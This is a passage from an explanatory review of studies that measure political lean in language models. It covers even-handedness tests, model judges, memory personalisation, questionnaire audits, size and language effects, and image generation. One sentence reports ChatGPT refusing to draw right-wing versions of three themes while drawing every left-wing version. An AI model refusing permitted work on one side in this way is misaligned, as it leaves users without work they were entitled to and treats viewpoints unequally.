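| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic treats the top four models as roughly equal. They differed more in how often they mentioned counterarguments. Opus 4.1 did so in 46 per cent of replies, Sonnet 4.5 in 35 per cent and Grok 4 in 34 per cent. Refusals were rare, with Llama 4 highest at 9 per cent.

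The models ran under different conditions. The Claude models ran with Anthropic's public system prompt, a text the model receives before any conversation, which includes instructions to be even-handed. Grok and Llama ran with their own system prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic acknowledges that a system prompt can change the result appreciably, so the lack of one may partly explain GPT-5's lower score, although Gemini scored highest without one.

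In 2026 Anthropic ran the same test on Claude Opus 4.8, again with the public system prompt, and published the results in the model's system card, a safety report released with the model. Opus 4.8 was about as even-handed as its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and mentioned opposing perspectives more often. It also refused least often of the three models compared.

### One model, two verdicts

Claude Opus 4.8 therefore did well on Anthropic's test but gave one-sided answers to 43 per cent of *The Washington Post*'s questions, and both results can be correct.

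The same model could be even-handed on Anthropic's paired essays and left-leaning on the newspaper's test. This would happen if it wrote equally good essays for higher and lower taxes on request, but always said yes and gave a reason when asked for a 30-word answer on whether the rich should pay more. A second model that mentioned both sides in every short answer, but wrote a weak essay whenever a user wanted the conservative case, would get the opposite results.

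Most of Anthropic's requests are already written from one side, so its test largely shows how well a model serves users who have made up their minds. *The Washington Post* asked questions without specifying a side, so its results show which arguments a model supplies by itself. The wording of the questions also influences the answers. One of OpenAI's neutral prompts asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, which encourages the model to list considerations. One of the newspaper's questions was whether government should decide what colleges teach "or should academic freedom prevail", which encourages the model to choose between two options and makes the second sound better.

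The system prompts also differed, with Anthropic instructing Opus 4.8 to be balanced and the newspaper instructing it to be brief. Conditions in the Claude app are closer to those in Anthropic's test, but a company that builds its own product on the model can write any instructions it likes.

### Models as judges

Collecting human ratings in a survey as large as Westwood and colleagues' costs too much to do for every release, so both developers used a *model judge*, a language model that rates another model's output. Hall objects that a model may be unable to detect a bias it shares, and that the public has little reason to trust a company that grades its own work. He also reports that models' judgements often differed from those of the American respondents.

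Anthropic checked its judge against others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94 per cent of the pairs and with OpenAI's GPT-5 on 92 per cent, whereas human raters in a similar exercise agreed with each other on only 85 per cent. This is less impressive than it sounds. About 90 per cent of the pairs in the main test counted as even-handed. Two judges who each gave out that label at random, nine times in ten, would agree on

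0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

or 82 per cent of pairs. The judges did better than that, but the room for improvement was small. Agreement also can't reveal an error that all the judges make, and models trained on similar text may well make the same ones.

GPT-5 and Claude, judging by the same written criteria, disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply remarked that the issue was complex instead of doing what the user asked, while Claude marked such pairs as failures. A model that tends to dodge requests from one political side would therefore score as more even-handed with GPT-5 as the judge than with Claude, though neither judge's interpretation of "even-handed" is obviously wrong.

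Model judges are more reliable when the question is simpler. In *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, GPT-5.6 Sol matched 178 of 180 labels given by *The Washington Post*. It only had to identify whether an answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. The harder cases were answers that raised a conservative idea but gave it little credence. Claude Fable 5, unlike GPT-5.6 Sol, often counted these as presenting both sides. This result is compatible with Hall's finding, because a model can recognise an argument and still misjudge how slanted an American reader would find the whole answer.

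Two of the four measures in Rozado's study used GPT-4o mini as the judge, so any political lean in that model would count twice in the combined ranking.

### Accounts with a memory

Nearly all these tests send questions from a blank account or through a programming interface, so the model has no information about the person asking. ChatGPT's memory feature, however, draws on a user's earlier conversations. If those conversations reveal the user's politics, the answers may adapt, much as they did when Törnberg and Schimmel stated the asker's party in the prompt.

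Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project tested this in the accounts of 160 ChatGPT users just before the US midterm elections of November 2026. It recruited them in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent the same questions through each person's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the administration's record, local election news and whom to vote for. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports the project's preliminary analysis, and its figures may change.

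Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans). They received the four answers to a question together, in random order, with no indication of which ones had used memory.

To separate the effect of memory from random variation, the researchers took the average gap between answers with and without memory and subtracted the average gap between answers given under the same setting. Suppose the two answers with memory score −2 and −1, and the two without score 0 and +1. The four gaps between answers with and without memory are 2, 3, 1 and 2, which average 2. The gap within each setting is 1, so the effect of memory is 2 − 1 = 1 point. If memory made no difference, the result would average zero.

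The effect was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party, left for Democrats and right for Republicans. Both effects are small, and the second is less certain statistically. The difference came mostly from what the answers emphasised, while their sources and tone hardly changed. Among 576 answers to requests for voting advice, the judges found two that endorsed a candidate, both with memory on.

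Single cases can show a much larger difference, but answers vary too much from one to the next for any one case to show what memory usually does. For a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy, the answer was rated 0 with memory off, but with memory on it recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3.

The study may understate personalisation overall, because even with memory off the model can often still see the user's name and approximate location. On the other hand, the judges may sometimes have recognised personalised answers from their details, although the answers were unlabelled.

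The size of the effect is fairly reassuring for audits from blank accounts, since a shift of a tenth of a point would not make a clearly left-leaning model neutral. But the shifts run in opposite directions for the two parties, so they largely cancel in a national average. An audit could get that average right and still miss a difference between what Democrats and Republicans read. Asking more questions from a blank account would not reveal that difference.

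## Differences between model families and sizes

When many models take the same test in one study, differences in their scores come from the models themselves or from how each model responds to that particular test.

### One audit of 33 models

*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) compares models from 14 developers on the same questionnaires. The January 2026 version covered 26 models, and the March 2026 version has 33 entries. The researchers gave 26 models each questionnaire ten times with an identical prompt, and gave seven models each questionnaire once under each of ten wordings. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick are in both groups, so the 33 entries cover 31 different models.

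The questionnaires were the Political Compass, 8values and SapplyValues. SapplyValues has 46 items and three axes: economic, authority versus liberty, and progressive versus conservative. It therefore separates attitudes to state power from attitudes to culture, whereas the Political Compass combines them in its social axis.

On the Political Compass, 31 of the 33 entries scored left and libertarian. One exception, Cohere's Command R, scored −1.4 on the economic axis and +0.6 on the social axis, just inside the authoritarian half. The other, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, scored +3.0 on the economic axis and −5.6 on the social axis, making it the only entry right of centre on economics.

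These are the average scores of the 26 models that took the tests ten times:

| Developer | Models | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 3 | −6.5 to −3.9 | −7.8 to −3.5 |
| OpenAI | 8 | −5.9 to −2.8 | −6.1 to −3.5 |
| Anthropic | 1 | −4.6 | −5.5 |
| Meta | 4 | −4.2 to −3.2 | −4.4 to −3.9 |
| Five Chinese developers | 5 | −4.1 to −2.0 | −4.9 to −2.6 |
| Microsoft | 1 | −4.0 | −3.7 |
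| Mistral (France) | 1 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| IBM | 1 | −1.9 | −1.4 |
| Cohere | 1 | −1.4 | +0.6 |
| xAI | 1 | −0.4 | −5.8 |

A model's developer is often a poor predictor of its score. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini are 3.1 points apart on the economic axis, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Mistral Medium 3, from companies on different continents, are 2.1 points apart. xAI's Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast differ by 3.5 points, although they were tested with slightly different prompts. Meta's four models are much closer together, though they span two generations.

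A model's rank also depends on the questionnaire. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the furthest left of the 26 models on the Political Compass's economic axis but eighteenth on the equality scale of 8values. Sakhawat and colleagues report a correlation of 0.92 between these two economic scales, but they appear to have calculated it from the test with seven models, where Grok 4.1 Fast is an extreme case. The published averages of the 26 models give a correlation of only about 0.7.

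Across the 26 models, social scores on the Political Compass had almost no correlation with SapplyValues scores for authority (0.05), but a fairly strong one with SapplyValues scores for cultural progressivism (0.64). Twenty-one of the 26 models scored on the authoritarian side of SapplyValues, mostly by a point or two. GPT-4.1, for example, scored −5.4 on the Political Compass's social axis, which counts as strongly libertarian, but +2.1 towards authority on SapplyValues. So when a study places a model in the "libertarian left" of the Political Compass, "libertarian" mostly means culturally progressive, and the label is poor evidence that the model would oppose a powerful state.

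### How eta squared can be high when scores are fragile

The seven models in the second group were each tested with ten prompt wordings from Röttger and colleagues' study to see whether wording matters. In that study, changing a verb had moved GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B by two or three points. Wording had much less effect on these seven models, with a standard deviation across wordings of between 0.1 and 0.4 points for each model on both Political Compass axes.

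Sakhawat and colleagues summarise this with *eta squared*, the share of the variation in scores that is due to which model took the test:

η² = variation between the models' averages / total variation

The total variation is the sum of the squared differences between each score and the overall average. The variation between models is the same sum, calculated after replacing each score with its model's average.

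Suppose model A scores −4.2 and −3.8 under two wordings, and model B scores −1.2 and −0.8. Their averages are −4 and −1, and the overall average is −2.5. The variation between models is 4 × 1.5² = 9 and the total variation is 9.16. Eta squared is therefore 9 / 9.16 = 0.98, which means nearly all the variation comes from the choice of model.

In the audit, eta squared was above 0.90 on eight of the nine axes and 0.73 on the ninth, the authority axis of SapplyValues. The wording never accounted for more than 0.02. One unusual model can inflate eta squared, and Grok 4.1 Fast accounts for almost three quarters of the variation between models on the Political Compass's economic axis. Without that model, eta squared on the axis would still be about 0.96.

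Language, answer format and the person asking could still have large effects despite this result, because eta squared only reflects the variation among the scores a study collects. If models A and B also take the test in a second language and both score two points further right in it, the variation between models becomes 8 × 1.5² = 18 and the total becomes 26.32. Eta squared then falls to 0.68, even though the difference between the models and their reaction to wording are unchanged. The first calculation left out the effect of language because every score came from the same language.

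The audit's ten prompt wordings differed in only one line. Every prompt stated that the model was answering a survey for academic research and required a code such as "SA" for "strongly agree" in a set format. The audit did not vary the language or the format of the answer keys, which affected scores in the tests by Debevc and colleagues. It also did not vary the supposed asker, whose politics moved most models across the centre in the experiment by Törnberg and Schimmel.

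In the audit, changing how answers were collected moved Llama 3 8B's scores by more than two and a half points, which is larger than most gaps between developers. The model scored −3.7 on the economic axis and −3.9 on the social axis when it wrote its answers. In a separate comparison, the researchers instead took the permitted answer to which the model assigned the highest probability, and it scored −1.0 and −1.3.

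A high eta squared is therefore evidence that the models differ under one fixed procedure and that rewording a line of the prompt will not change their order. A different procedure could still produce a different order.

### Test position and the labelling of news

Political scores would matter more if they predicted how a model handles political work. Sakhawat and colleagues tested whether they do by having the 26 models rate 1,063 English-language news articles from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right). The researchers then compared the ratings with labels from Ground News, a news aggregator that combines three organisations' ratings of each outlet.

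On average, the models placed articles 0.26 points to the left of the label. Microsoft's Phi 3.5 had the largest shift, at −1.06, and only GPT-5 nano and GPT-4.1 mini did not shift left. The models did worst on articles from far-right outlets. They identified 2 per cent of these correctly, with an average error of 1.88 points, compared with 19 per cent and 1.31 points for articles from far-left outlets.

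A general shift to the left would explain most of this asymmetry, even though it looks like a political blind spot. At the ends of the scale, a model can only err towards the middle. A shift of 0.26 points to the left therefore adds 0.26 to the error on far-right articles and subtracts 0.26 from the error on far-left ones. The resulting gap of 0.52 is close to the observed 0.57.

The models' questionnaire scores did not significantly predict their labelling errors. The researchers ran three regressions:

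- Economic scores on the Political Compass had almost no relationship with errors on right-leaning articles (p = 0.86).
- The economic and societal scores from 8values did not predict how models shifted articles from centrist outlets (p = 0.24 and 0.79).
- Progressive scores on SapplyValues came closest to predicting the gap between errors on far-right and far-left articles (p = 0.07). The more progressive models had the *smaller* gap, which is the opposite of what a partisan blind spot would produce.

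The absence of a significant result is weak evidence that no relationship exists. The regressions covered only 26 models, nearly all on the same side of the scale, so the scores varied little. The labels are also crude because they are assigned by outlet, so a routine report on a road accident counts as far right if a far-right outlet published it. Still, the data give no reason to assume that a model with a score of −6 will label news worse, or in a more partisan way, than one with a score of −2.

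### Do larger models lean further left?

Two studies from 2025 found political differences between models, at least on questionnaires. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* compares seven models from three families: Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Qwen 3 (8B, 14B and 32B) and Cohere's Aya Expanse (8B and 32B), which was built for many languages. The researchers gave the models the official Political Compass test in 14 languages, mostly European, with 11 wordings of the prompt translated into each language.

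In all three families, the larger models scored further towards the libertarian left. The difference was clearest in Aya Expanse. The 8B model's scores for the 14 languages were scattered around the centre, across several quarters of the chart, while nearly all of the 32B model's scores clustered in the left-libertarian quarter. In the larger Aya and Qwen models, the scores for English were among the most left-libertarian.

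The pattern was less clear in Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian. In Turkish, Aya Expanse 8B scored firmly on the authoritarian right, and the 32B model scored closer to the centre but did not reach it. Llama 3.1 70B also stayed close to the centre in Turkish and Slovenian.

The researchers also compared every pair of languages, 91 pairs on each axis. For Aya Expanse, the number of pairs with significantly different social scores rose from 28 in the 8B model to 53 in the 32B model. The researchers suggest that larger models represent ideology in more detail in each language. The increase could also occur because a larger model's answers vary less when the wording changes, which would make the same difference between two languages easier to detect.

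*Large Means Left* tests models on the 38 statements of the 2025 Wahl-O-Mat, in German and in English. The models come from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, plus two trained to reason at length, DeepSeek R1 and Simplescaling S1. For each statement, a model gets one point of agreement with a party if they give the same answer, half a point if only one of them is neutral, and no points if their answers are opposite.

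The researchers then imagine a parliament in which each party's seats are proportional to its agreement with the model. They give the parties positions in the order of the real seating plan: Die Linke −1, the SPD −0.5, the Greens 0, the CDU/CSU +0.5 and the AfD +1. The model's score is the average position of a seat. If a model agrees with the five parties on 70, 65, 65, 50 and 35 per cent of the statements, its score is

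(−70 − 32.5 + 0 + 25 + 35) / 285 = −0.15

or 15 per cent to the left. The models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged 9 per cent to the left, the 32B models 14 per cent, and the larger ones 22 per cent. Ranking the models by score also ranked them by size. The newer Llama 3 models scored about 3 percentage points further left than the equivalent Llama 2 models. Changing the language moved a model's score by 3.5 points on average, though not always in the same direction.

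The scale measures political lean only roughly. The Greens sit in the middle of the seating plan, so agreeing with them moves a model's score towards zero, although few German voters would call them centrist. Random or neutral answers also move the score towards zero.

*Beyond Partisan Leaning* (Peng, Yang and Lee, 2024) measured how models respond to separate political topics without giving them a role to play. Most models leaned left or centre-left, and neither their size nor whether their parameters were public strongly predicted their behaviour.

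### A different trend in news summaries

The size trend also changes when models summarise news, a task that does not require them to take a position. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, gave 13 models sets of articles about the same event, with equal numbers from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers. A classifier, a small model trained to recognise the political leaning of news, then estimated what share of each summary was left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. A balanced summary would score about 33 per cent in each category.

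| Model | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 41% | 21% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 30% | 7% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27% | 18% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25% | 9% | 66% |
| Llama 3 1B | 31% | 20% | 50% |
| Llama 3 3B | 37% | 6% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 7% | 54% |
| Llama 3 70B | 38% | 5% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 54% | 7% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48% | 4% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44% | 8% | 48% |
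| Qwen2.5 32B | 46% | 6% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 27% | 22% | 51% |

In ten of the 13 models, right-leaning content had a larger share than left-leaning content. Gemma 3 moved sharply to the right between 1B and 4B, then fluctuated at larger sizes. Llama 3 changed little with size. Qwen2.5 started on the left and moved gradually to the right as size increased, with a sudden drop in left-leaning content at 72B.

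The larger Gemma 3 models looked further left than the smaller ones on the questionnaire that Debevc and colleagues used, but further right in the summaries the models wrote.

The summary results depend heavily on the classifier. The low share of summaries rated centrist could mean that models drop moderate material, as Huang and colleagues conclude, or that the classifier rarely rates anything as centrist. Running it on the original articles as well would help show which explanation is right. Comparisons between models are safer because all the summaries went through the same classifier. But the Llama 3 sizes come from three different releases (3.1, 3.2 and 3.3), so differences between them could reflect version as well as size.

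### What could cause the size trend

Larger models might have a stronger political lean. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* and *Large Means Left* both point to the training data as a likely source of the lean, and the former suggests that larger models can pick up subtler political patterns in that data. Larger models also separate left-wing from far-right politicians more sharply in sentiment tests, which fits this explanation.

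Better understanding of the items could produce the same trend with no change in lean. Suppose that a model family gives the left-wing answer to 70 per cent of the items it understands and guesses on the rest. If a small model understands a quarter of the items, its share of left-wing answers is

0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 50 = 55 per cent

and if a large one understands 85 per cent of them, its share is

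0.85 × 70 + 0.15 × 50 = 67 per cent

Debevc and colleagues found these shares for the smallest and largest Qwen 3 models. The invented numbers show that the trend alone can't rule this out, but they don't prove that it happened.

If understanding is the main cause, the trend should level off once models understand nearly everything. The audit by Sakhawat and colleagues offers some support for this. In both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the smallest version, nano, is closest to the centre on the economic axis. GPT-4.1 mini has the same score as GPT-4.1, and GPT-5 mini is slightly further left than GPT-5. The Wahl-O-Mat result is evidence against levelling off, because scores kept rising above 32B. However, the 32B models were the two reasoning models and the larger ones were Llamas, so that comparison is between different families as well as different sizes.

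Compliance with the instructions, which is distinct from understanding, did not consistently improve with model size. Llama 3.1 70B gave far fewer unusable answers than the 8B version in most languages, Qwen 3 gave almost none at any size, and Aya Expanse gave more at 32B than at 8B in 12 of the 14 languages. All three families still moved left with size, so a change in unusable answers can't be the common cause.

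Developers may also post-train large and small models differently. Before post-training, Llama 3 8B and 70B had nearly the same economic score in the audit, −0.6 and −0.5. Afterwards they scored −1.0 and −4.2. These scores come from the models' most probable answers, but when the post-trained models wrote their answers, they scored −3.7 and −3.8. The size effect in this pair depends on how the researchers collected the answers, so it is weak evidence about post-training.

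The smallest models are known to give near-random answers, so better understanding of the test items probably explains much of the rise in measured lean from the smallest models to mid-sized ones. There is little evidence that the lean itself keeps growing beyond that. Released model families can't show what role post-training plays, because their members differ in more than size. A cleaner test would be to train models of several sizes on the same data, post-train them identically, and check whether each one can tell which side an item favours before measuring its lean.

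### The developer's country and the language of the prompt

A left-right score can also miss differences that matter more between countries than within them. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) used a method that does not fix the political axes in advance. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported, using prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". In a new conversation, the same model then read the description and rated what its writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive".

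The researchers tagged each figure with causes such as environmentalism, free markets or support for the European Union, using 61 tags in all, and averaged the ratings for each tag. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the dimensions along which the models differed most. The largest dimension ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism and accounted for 55 per cent of the variation. The next ran from criticism of China to support for a multipolar, free-market world order and accounted for 11 per cent.

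Political leanings varied with both language and region. Answers in English, French and Spanish were on the progressive side, and models made for Arabic speakers were at the other extreme. Buyl and colleagues compared American models prompted in English with Chinese models prompted in Chinese. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

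Models from the same country also differed. Among the American models, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to figures associated with progressive causes, while xAI's Grok 1.5 was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and central authority. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's to Gemini. In China, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to figures linked with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's model, which is aimed at the domestic market, was more favourable to those linked with central planning.

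The paper's title claims more than the experiment can show. Developers choose their training texts and post-training methods, but they also work with the texts available in their languages, and Buyl and colleagues say they did not try to identify what caused the differences between models. Each model also rated its own descriptions, so a difference between two models could come from the descriptions or from the ratings.

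Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, separate country from language more clearly. They tested five American models, two Chinese ones and a French one in English and in Mandarin. Each model answered 39 questions about the leader of each of 197 countries, such as whether it approved of how the leader handled the economy. The scores run from −1 (unfavourable) to +1 (favourable). The table shows how much higher the average score was for democratic leaders than for authoritarian ones:

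| Model | Developer's country | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Beta | US | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-235B | China | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Ministral 8B | France | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek V3 | China | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | US | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | US | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | US | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | US | 0.14 | 0.15 |

When prompted in English, the two Chinese models favoured democratic leaders by a wider margin than four of the five American models did. In Mandarin, the margin shrank for six of the eight models, including three American ones and the French one. The language of the prompt therefore seems to matter more here than the developer's country. Claude and Grok refused to answer many questions, so their figures are less reliable.

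The study also used the F-scale, a 1950 questionnaire on authoritarian attitudes, scored from 1 to 6, with higher scores indicating more authoritarian answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected authoritarian statements most strongly in English, averaging 1.9 and 2.0. Llama 4 Maverick, an American model, had the highest score, 3.9, in Mandarin.

On ordinary left-right measures, Chinese models score much like other models. All the Chinese models in the audit by Sakhawat and colleagues scored on the libertarian left. In *Large Means Left*, the American S1 scored only 1.8 percentage points further left than the Chinese DeepSeek R1, though that compares one model from each country. Chinese models are more likely to differ visibly from others on questions about China, its allies and its critics, especially when the prompt is in Chinese.

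### Grok and models marketed as conservative

Grok differs from other models in several tests, but not always in the same direction. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed, since some evaluations place Grok with the left-leaning majority and another finds it to be the only right-leaning model of eight.

Of the 26 models in the audit that took SapplyValues ten times, Grok 4 was the only one to the right of centre on the economic axis, at +1.5. It was also by far the furthest from the authoritarian end of the state-power axis, at −4.4, and had the second-highest score for cultural progressivism, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. That profile resembles a free-market libertarian's more than a conservative's.

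*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, March 2026), a role-play test, also found a difference between models. It put eight models through 20 scenarios, such as a city declaring itself a sanctuary for immigrants. Each scenario had four stages that increased the pressure to take a side. Three model judges rated the values in the replies on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Seven models averaged between +25 and +39, while Grok averaged −8. Grok's scores varied so much between scenarios that its average was not significantly different from zero.

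Khetan and Khetan also gave the judges a deliberately balanced reply, which scored about +15, so zero is not neutral on this scale. Relative to that score, Grok was 23 points to the right, and the other models were between 9 and 23 points to the left. One of the judges was a Grok model, but the three judges' scores agreed closely.

On Swedish election issues, Grok looked more conventionally conservative. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (September 2026) compares six models' positions on 107 proposals, and Grok's positions correlated least with the other models'. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (for), Grok scored +1.5 on allowing the deportation of people with dual citizenship, while the other five models averaged +0.7. On introducing a third legal gender, it scored −0.5 and the others averaged +0.8. These results are hard to reconcile with Grok 4's high score for cultural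 progressivism. The difference could come from the model version, or from asking about specific laws instead of general principles.

Tests of free text give the least support to the idea that Grok is right-wing. Grok leaned left in both the survey of American readers in late summer 2025 and *The Washington Post*'s test of June 2026. In the *Post*'s test, Gab's conservative model Arya also often gave only left-leaning arguments. The sample was too small to establish Arya's overall leaning, but it shows that a model labeled conservative does not always give right-leaning answers.

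xAI's model also writes Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that opened in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026), from November, compares its biographies of American politicians with Wikipedia's, using a classifier for political text. On average, Grokipedia moved Republicans' biographies to the right and left Democrats' where they were. Its account of an abortion law that Ohio's governor Mike DeWine signed in 2019, for example, opens by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier gave that version a probability of nearly 100 per cent of supporting conservatives, and Wikipedia's version a probability of nearly zero. A user who asked Grok for a short answer on abortion might see no such lean, because xAI can give the model different instructions for each product.

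## Political lean when models read or make images

Nearly all the scores so far come from typed questions and typed answers. But ChatGPT can also make images, most new models can read them, and some accept speech. A political lean could appear in the images a model makes, in what it writes about an image it is given, or in its answer to an ordinary opinion question presented as an image or a recording. Each needs its own test, because a chatbot that makes left-wing images might still give centrist answers to a photographed questionnaire.

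There is much less evidence about political lean when models read or make images than when they work with text. The most detailed studies of how models make and read images each cover a single OpenAI system, tested in 2024 or earlier. No study appears to have given a model the same left-right items in several forms, although research on other subjects shows how to do it.

### One chatbot tested by quiz, essay and picture

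In *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) tested ChatGPT in three ways, so readers can compare their image results with text results for nearly the same system.

The researchers first gave GPT-4 the Pew political typology quiz and told it to answer as an "average American." They collected 200 sets of answers, changing the order of the questions each time, and compared them with real Americans' answers to Pew's 2021 survey. Respondents counted as left-wing if they rated Joe Biden at 70 or more out of 100 and Donald Trump at 15 or less, and as right-wing if they did the reverse.

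Motoki and colleagues converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 1 and fitted a straight line through the averages for 19 questions:

GPT-4's average American = 0.032 + 0.752 × left-wing Americans' answer

real average American = 0.240 + 0.447 × left-wing Americans' answer

If left-wing Americans' average answer is 0.10 higher on one question than on another, GPT-4's answer is typically about 0.075 higher and the public's about 0.045 higher. Neither GPT-4's answers nor the public's follow those of right-wing Americans, with slopes of 0.056 and 0.051 respectively. Motoki and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 portrays the average American as further left than the real one.

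A steeper slope can also have another cause. Suppose that 70 per cent of the public says yes to one question and 30 per cent to another, and that the shares among left-wing Americans are 90 and 10 per cent. The public's slope is

(0.7 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.5

A model that always gives the majority's answer scores 1 and 0, so its slope is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. It looks far more left-wing than the public, though both its answers match the majority view. Something similar may have happened with GPT-4, whose answers to some questions, such as those on equal rights and religious policy, barely changed over the 200 rounds. Stretching the real public's averages by a factor of 1.68 would reproduce the slope of 0.752 and raise the slope for right-wing answers only to about 0.09, well within the margin of error of GPT-4's figure. So the quiz shows that GPT-4's average American differs from the real one,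 but the slopes alone can't show that the difference is a shift to the left.

The essay test is less open to this objection. ChatGPT first named the theme of each quiz question in five words or fewer, for example "Government size and services". For each theme, GPT-4 then wrote 20 one-paragraph opinion essays from a "general" perspective, 20 from a left-wing perspective and 20 from a right-wing perspective. A smaller language model, RoBERTa, compared each general essay with each partisan essay on the same theme, giving 400 comparisons per theme for each side.

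The general essays were closer to the left-wing essays on 13 of the 19 themes and closer to the right-wing ones on four, with two ties. They leaned left most on government size and offensive speech, and leaned right most on US military supremacy and US superiority. If coin tosses had decided the 17 themes that weren't ties, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 20. At least two of those 17 were nearly ties, with averages no more than 0.01 apart. These results are moderate evidence of a left lean and good evidence that the lean depended on the subject.

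### Pictures from DALL·E 3

For the picture test, Motoki and colleagues asked ChatGPT in January and February 2024 for an "artistic representation" of each theme, again from a general, a left-wing and a right-wing perspective. ChatGPT wrote a detailed description of each picture and passed it to DALL·E 3, a separate image generator. The researchers saved both the descriptions and the pictures, and asked models to score from 0 to 100 how similar the general version was to each partisan version.

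| Judge | What it compared | Average lead of the left-wing version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | pictures | 23.9 points |
| GPT-4 | written descriptions | 26.6 points |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | written descriptions | 25.5 points |

On government size, GPT-4V gave the left-wing picture a score of 75 and the right-wing one 30. The general and left-wing pictures were colourful and showed a government in harmony with its people, while the right-wing picture was a sombre black-and-white scene of an oppressive state and a poor population. On military supremacy, GPT-4V gave the left-wing picture 20 and the right-wing one 85. The general and right-wing pictures showed aircraft carriers and fighter jets, while the left-wing one showed a mechanical figure resembling the Grim Reaper among peace protesters. ChatGPT also refused to draw the right-wing version of three themes (racial and ethnic equality, racial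 disparities, and transgender acceptance) but never refused a left-wing version.

The gap is large, and all three judges found it. How much it says about image generation is another matter.

The image test used only one picture for each theme and perspective, while the essay test used 20 texts, so the result for any single theme is weak evidence. If ChatGPT had drawn a cheerful small-town scene for the right-wing view of government, for example, the result for that theme might have been different. Averaging over 19 themes reduces this problem, and the standard errors of about 5 to 6 points already account for variation between themes.

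The judges were models, and two of them came from the company that made the chatbot. Gemini, which came from a competitor, showed the same overall gap, but its results differed from GPT-4's on corporate profit, military supremacy and Republicans' freedom of expression. These results don't show that people would see the pictures the same way. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) notes that few benchmarks compare models' interpretations of political images with real people's responses. The order of the pictures may also have mattered. The judge had to choose whether the first picture was more like the second or the third, and Motoki and colleagues list them as general, left-wing and right-wing without mentioning any shuffling. A judge that tends to prefer the first pair, the general and left-wing pictures, would add to the left's lead, though the military result shows that order didn't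 determine every outcome.

The judges that read only ChatGPT's written descriptions found about the same gap as the judge that looked at the pictures. Most of the lean was therefore probably in the descriptions before DALL·E 3 drew anything, which makes the picture test largely a second test of GPT-4's writing. To test the image generator itself, researchers would have to send it their own neutral descriptions directly.

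*Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) prompted two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux-1, with political labels and looked for stereotypes in the pictures. Up to half the people in pictures of a "communist" or a "terrorist" were overweight, compared with none for "democrat". This links one left-wing label to an unflattering stereotype, but does not show which policies a generator's pictures favour.

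The choice of themes may also have tilted the result. In both examples above, the general picture celebrated its subject, so it resembled the picture from whichever side approves of that subject. Several other themes, such as racial equality and transgender acceptance, are ones the left is more inclined to celebrate. An image generator that made everything look attractive would then seem left-wing, just as a model that tends to agree with any statement can seem left-wing on a questionnaire where agreement mostly counts as a left-wing answer. Asking for pictures of opposite themes, such as "limits on government", would show how much of the gap comes from the choice of themes.

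Motoki and colleagues write that the left lean was stronger in pictures than in text, but this comparison is weak because the two tests used different similarity scores. Stray and colleagues' 2026 study, which collected 208,152 human ratings, also found a left lean in text. The default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama models leaned liberal, but Grok's did not. Those ratings cover only written answers, so they can't show whether current image generators behave as ChatGPT and DALL·E 3 did in early 2024.

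### Guessing a candidate's politics from a face

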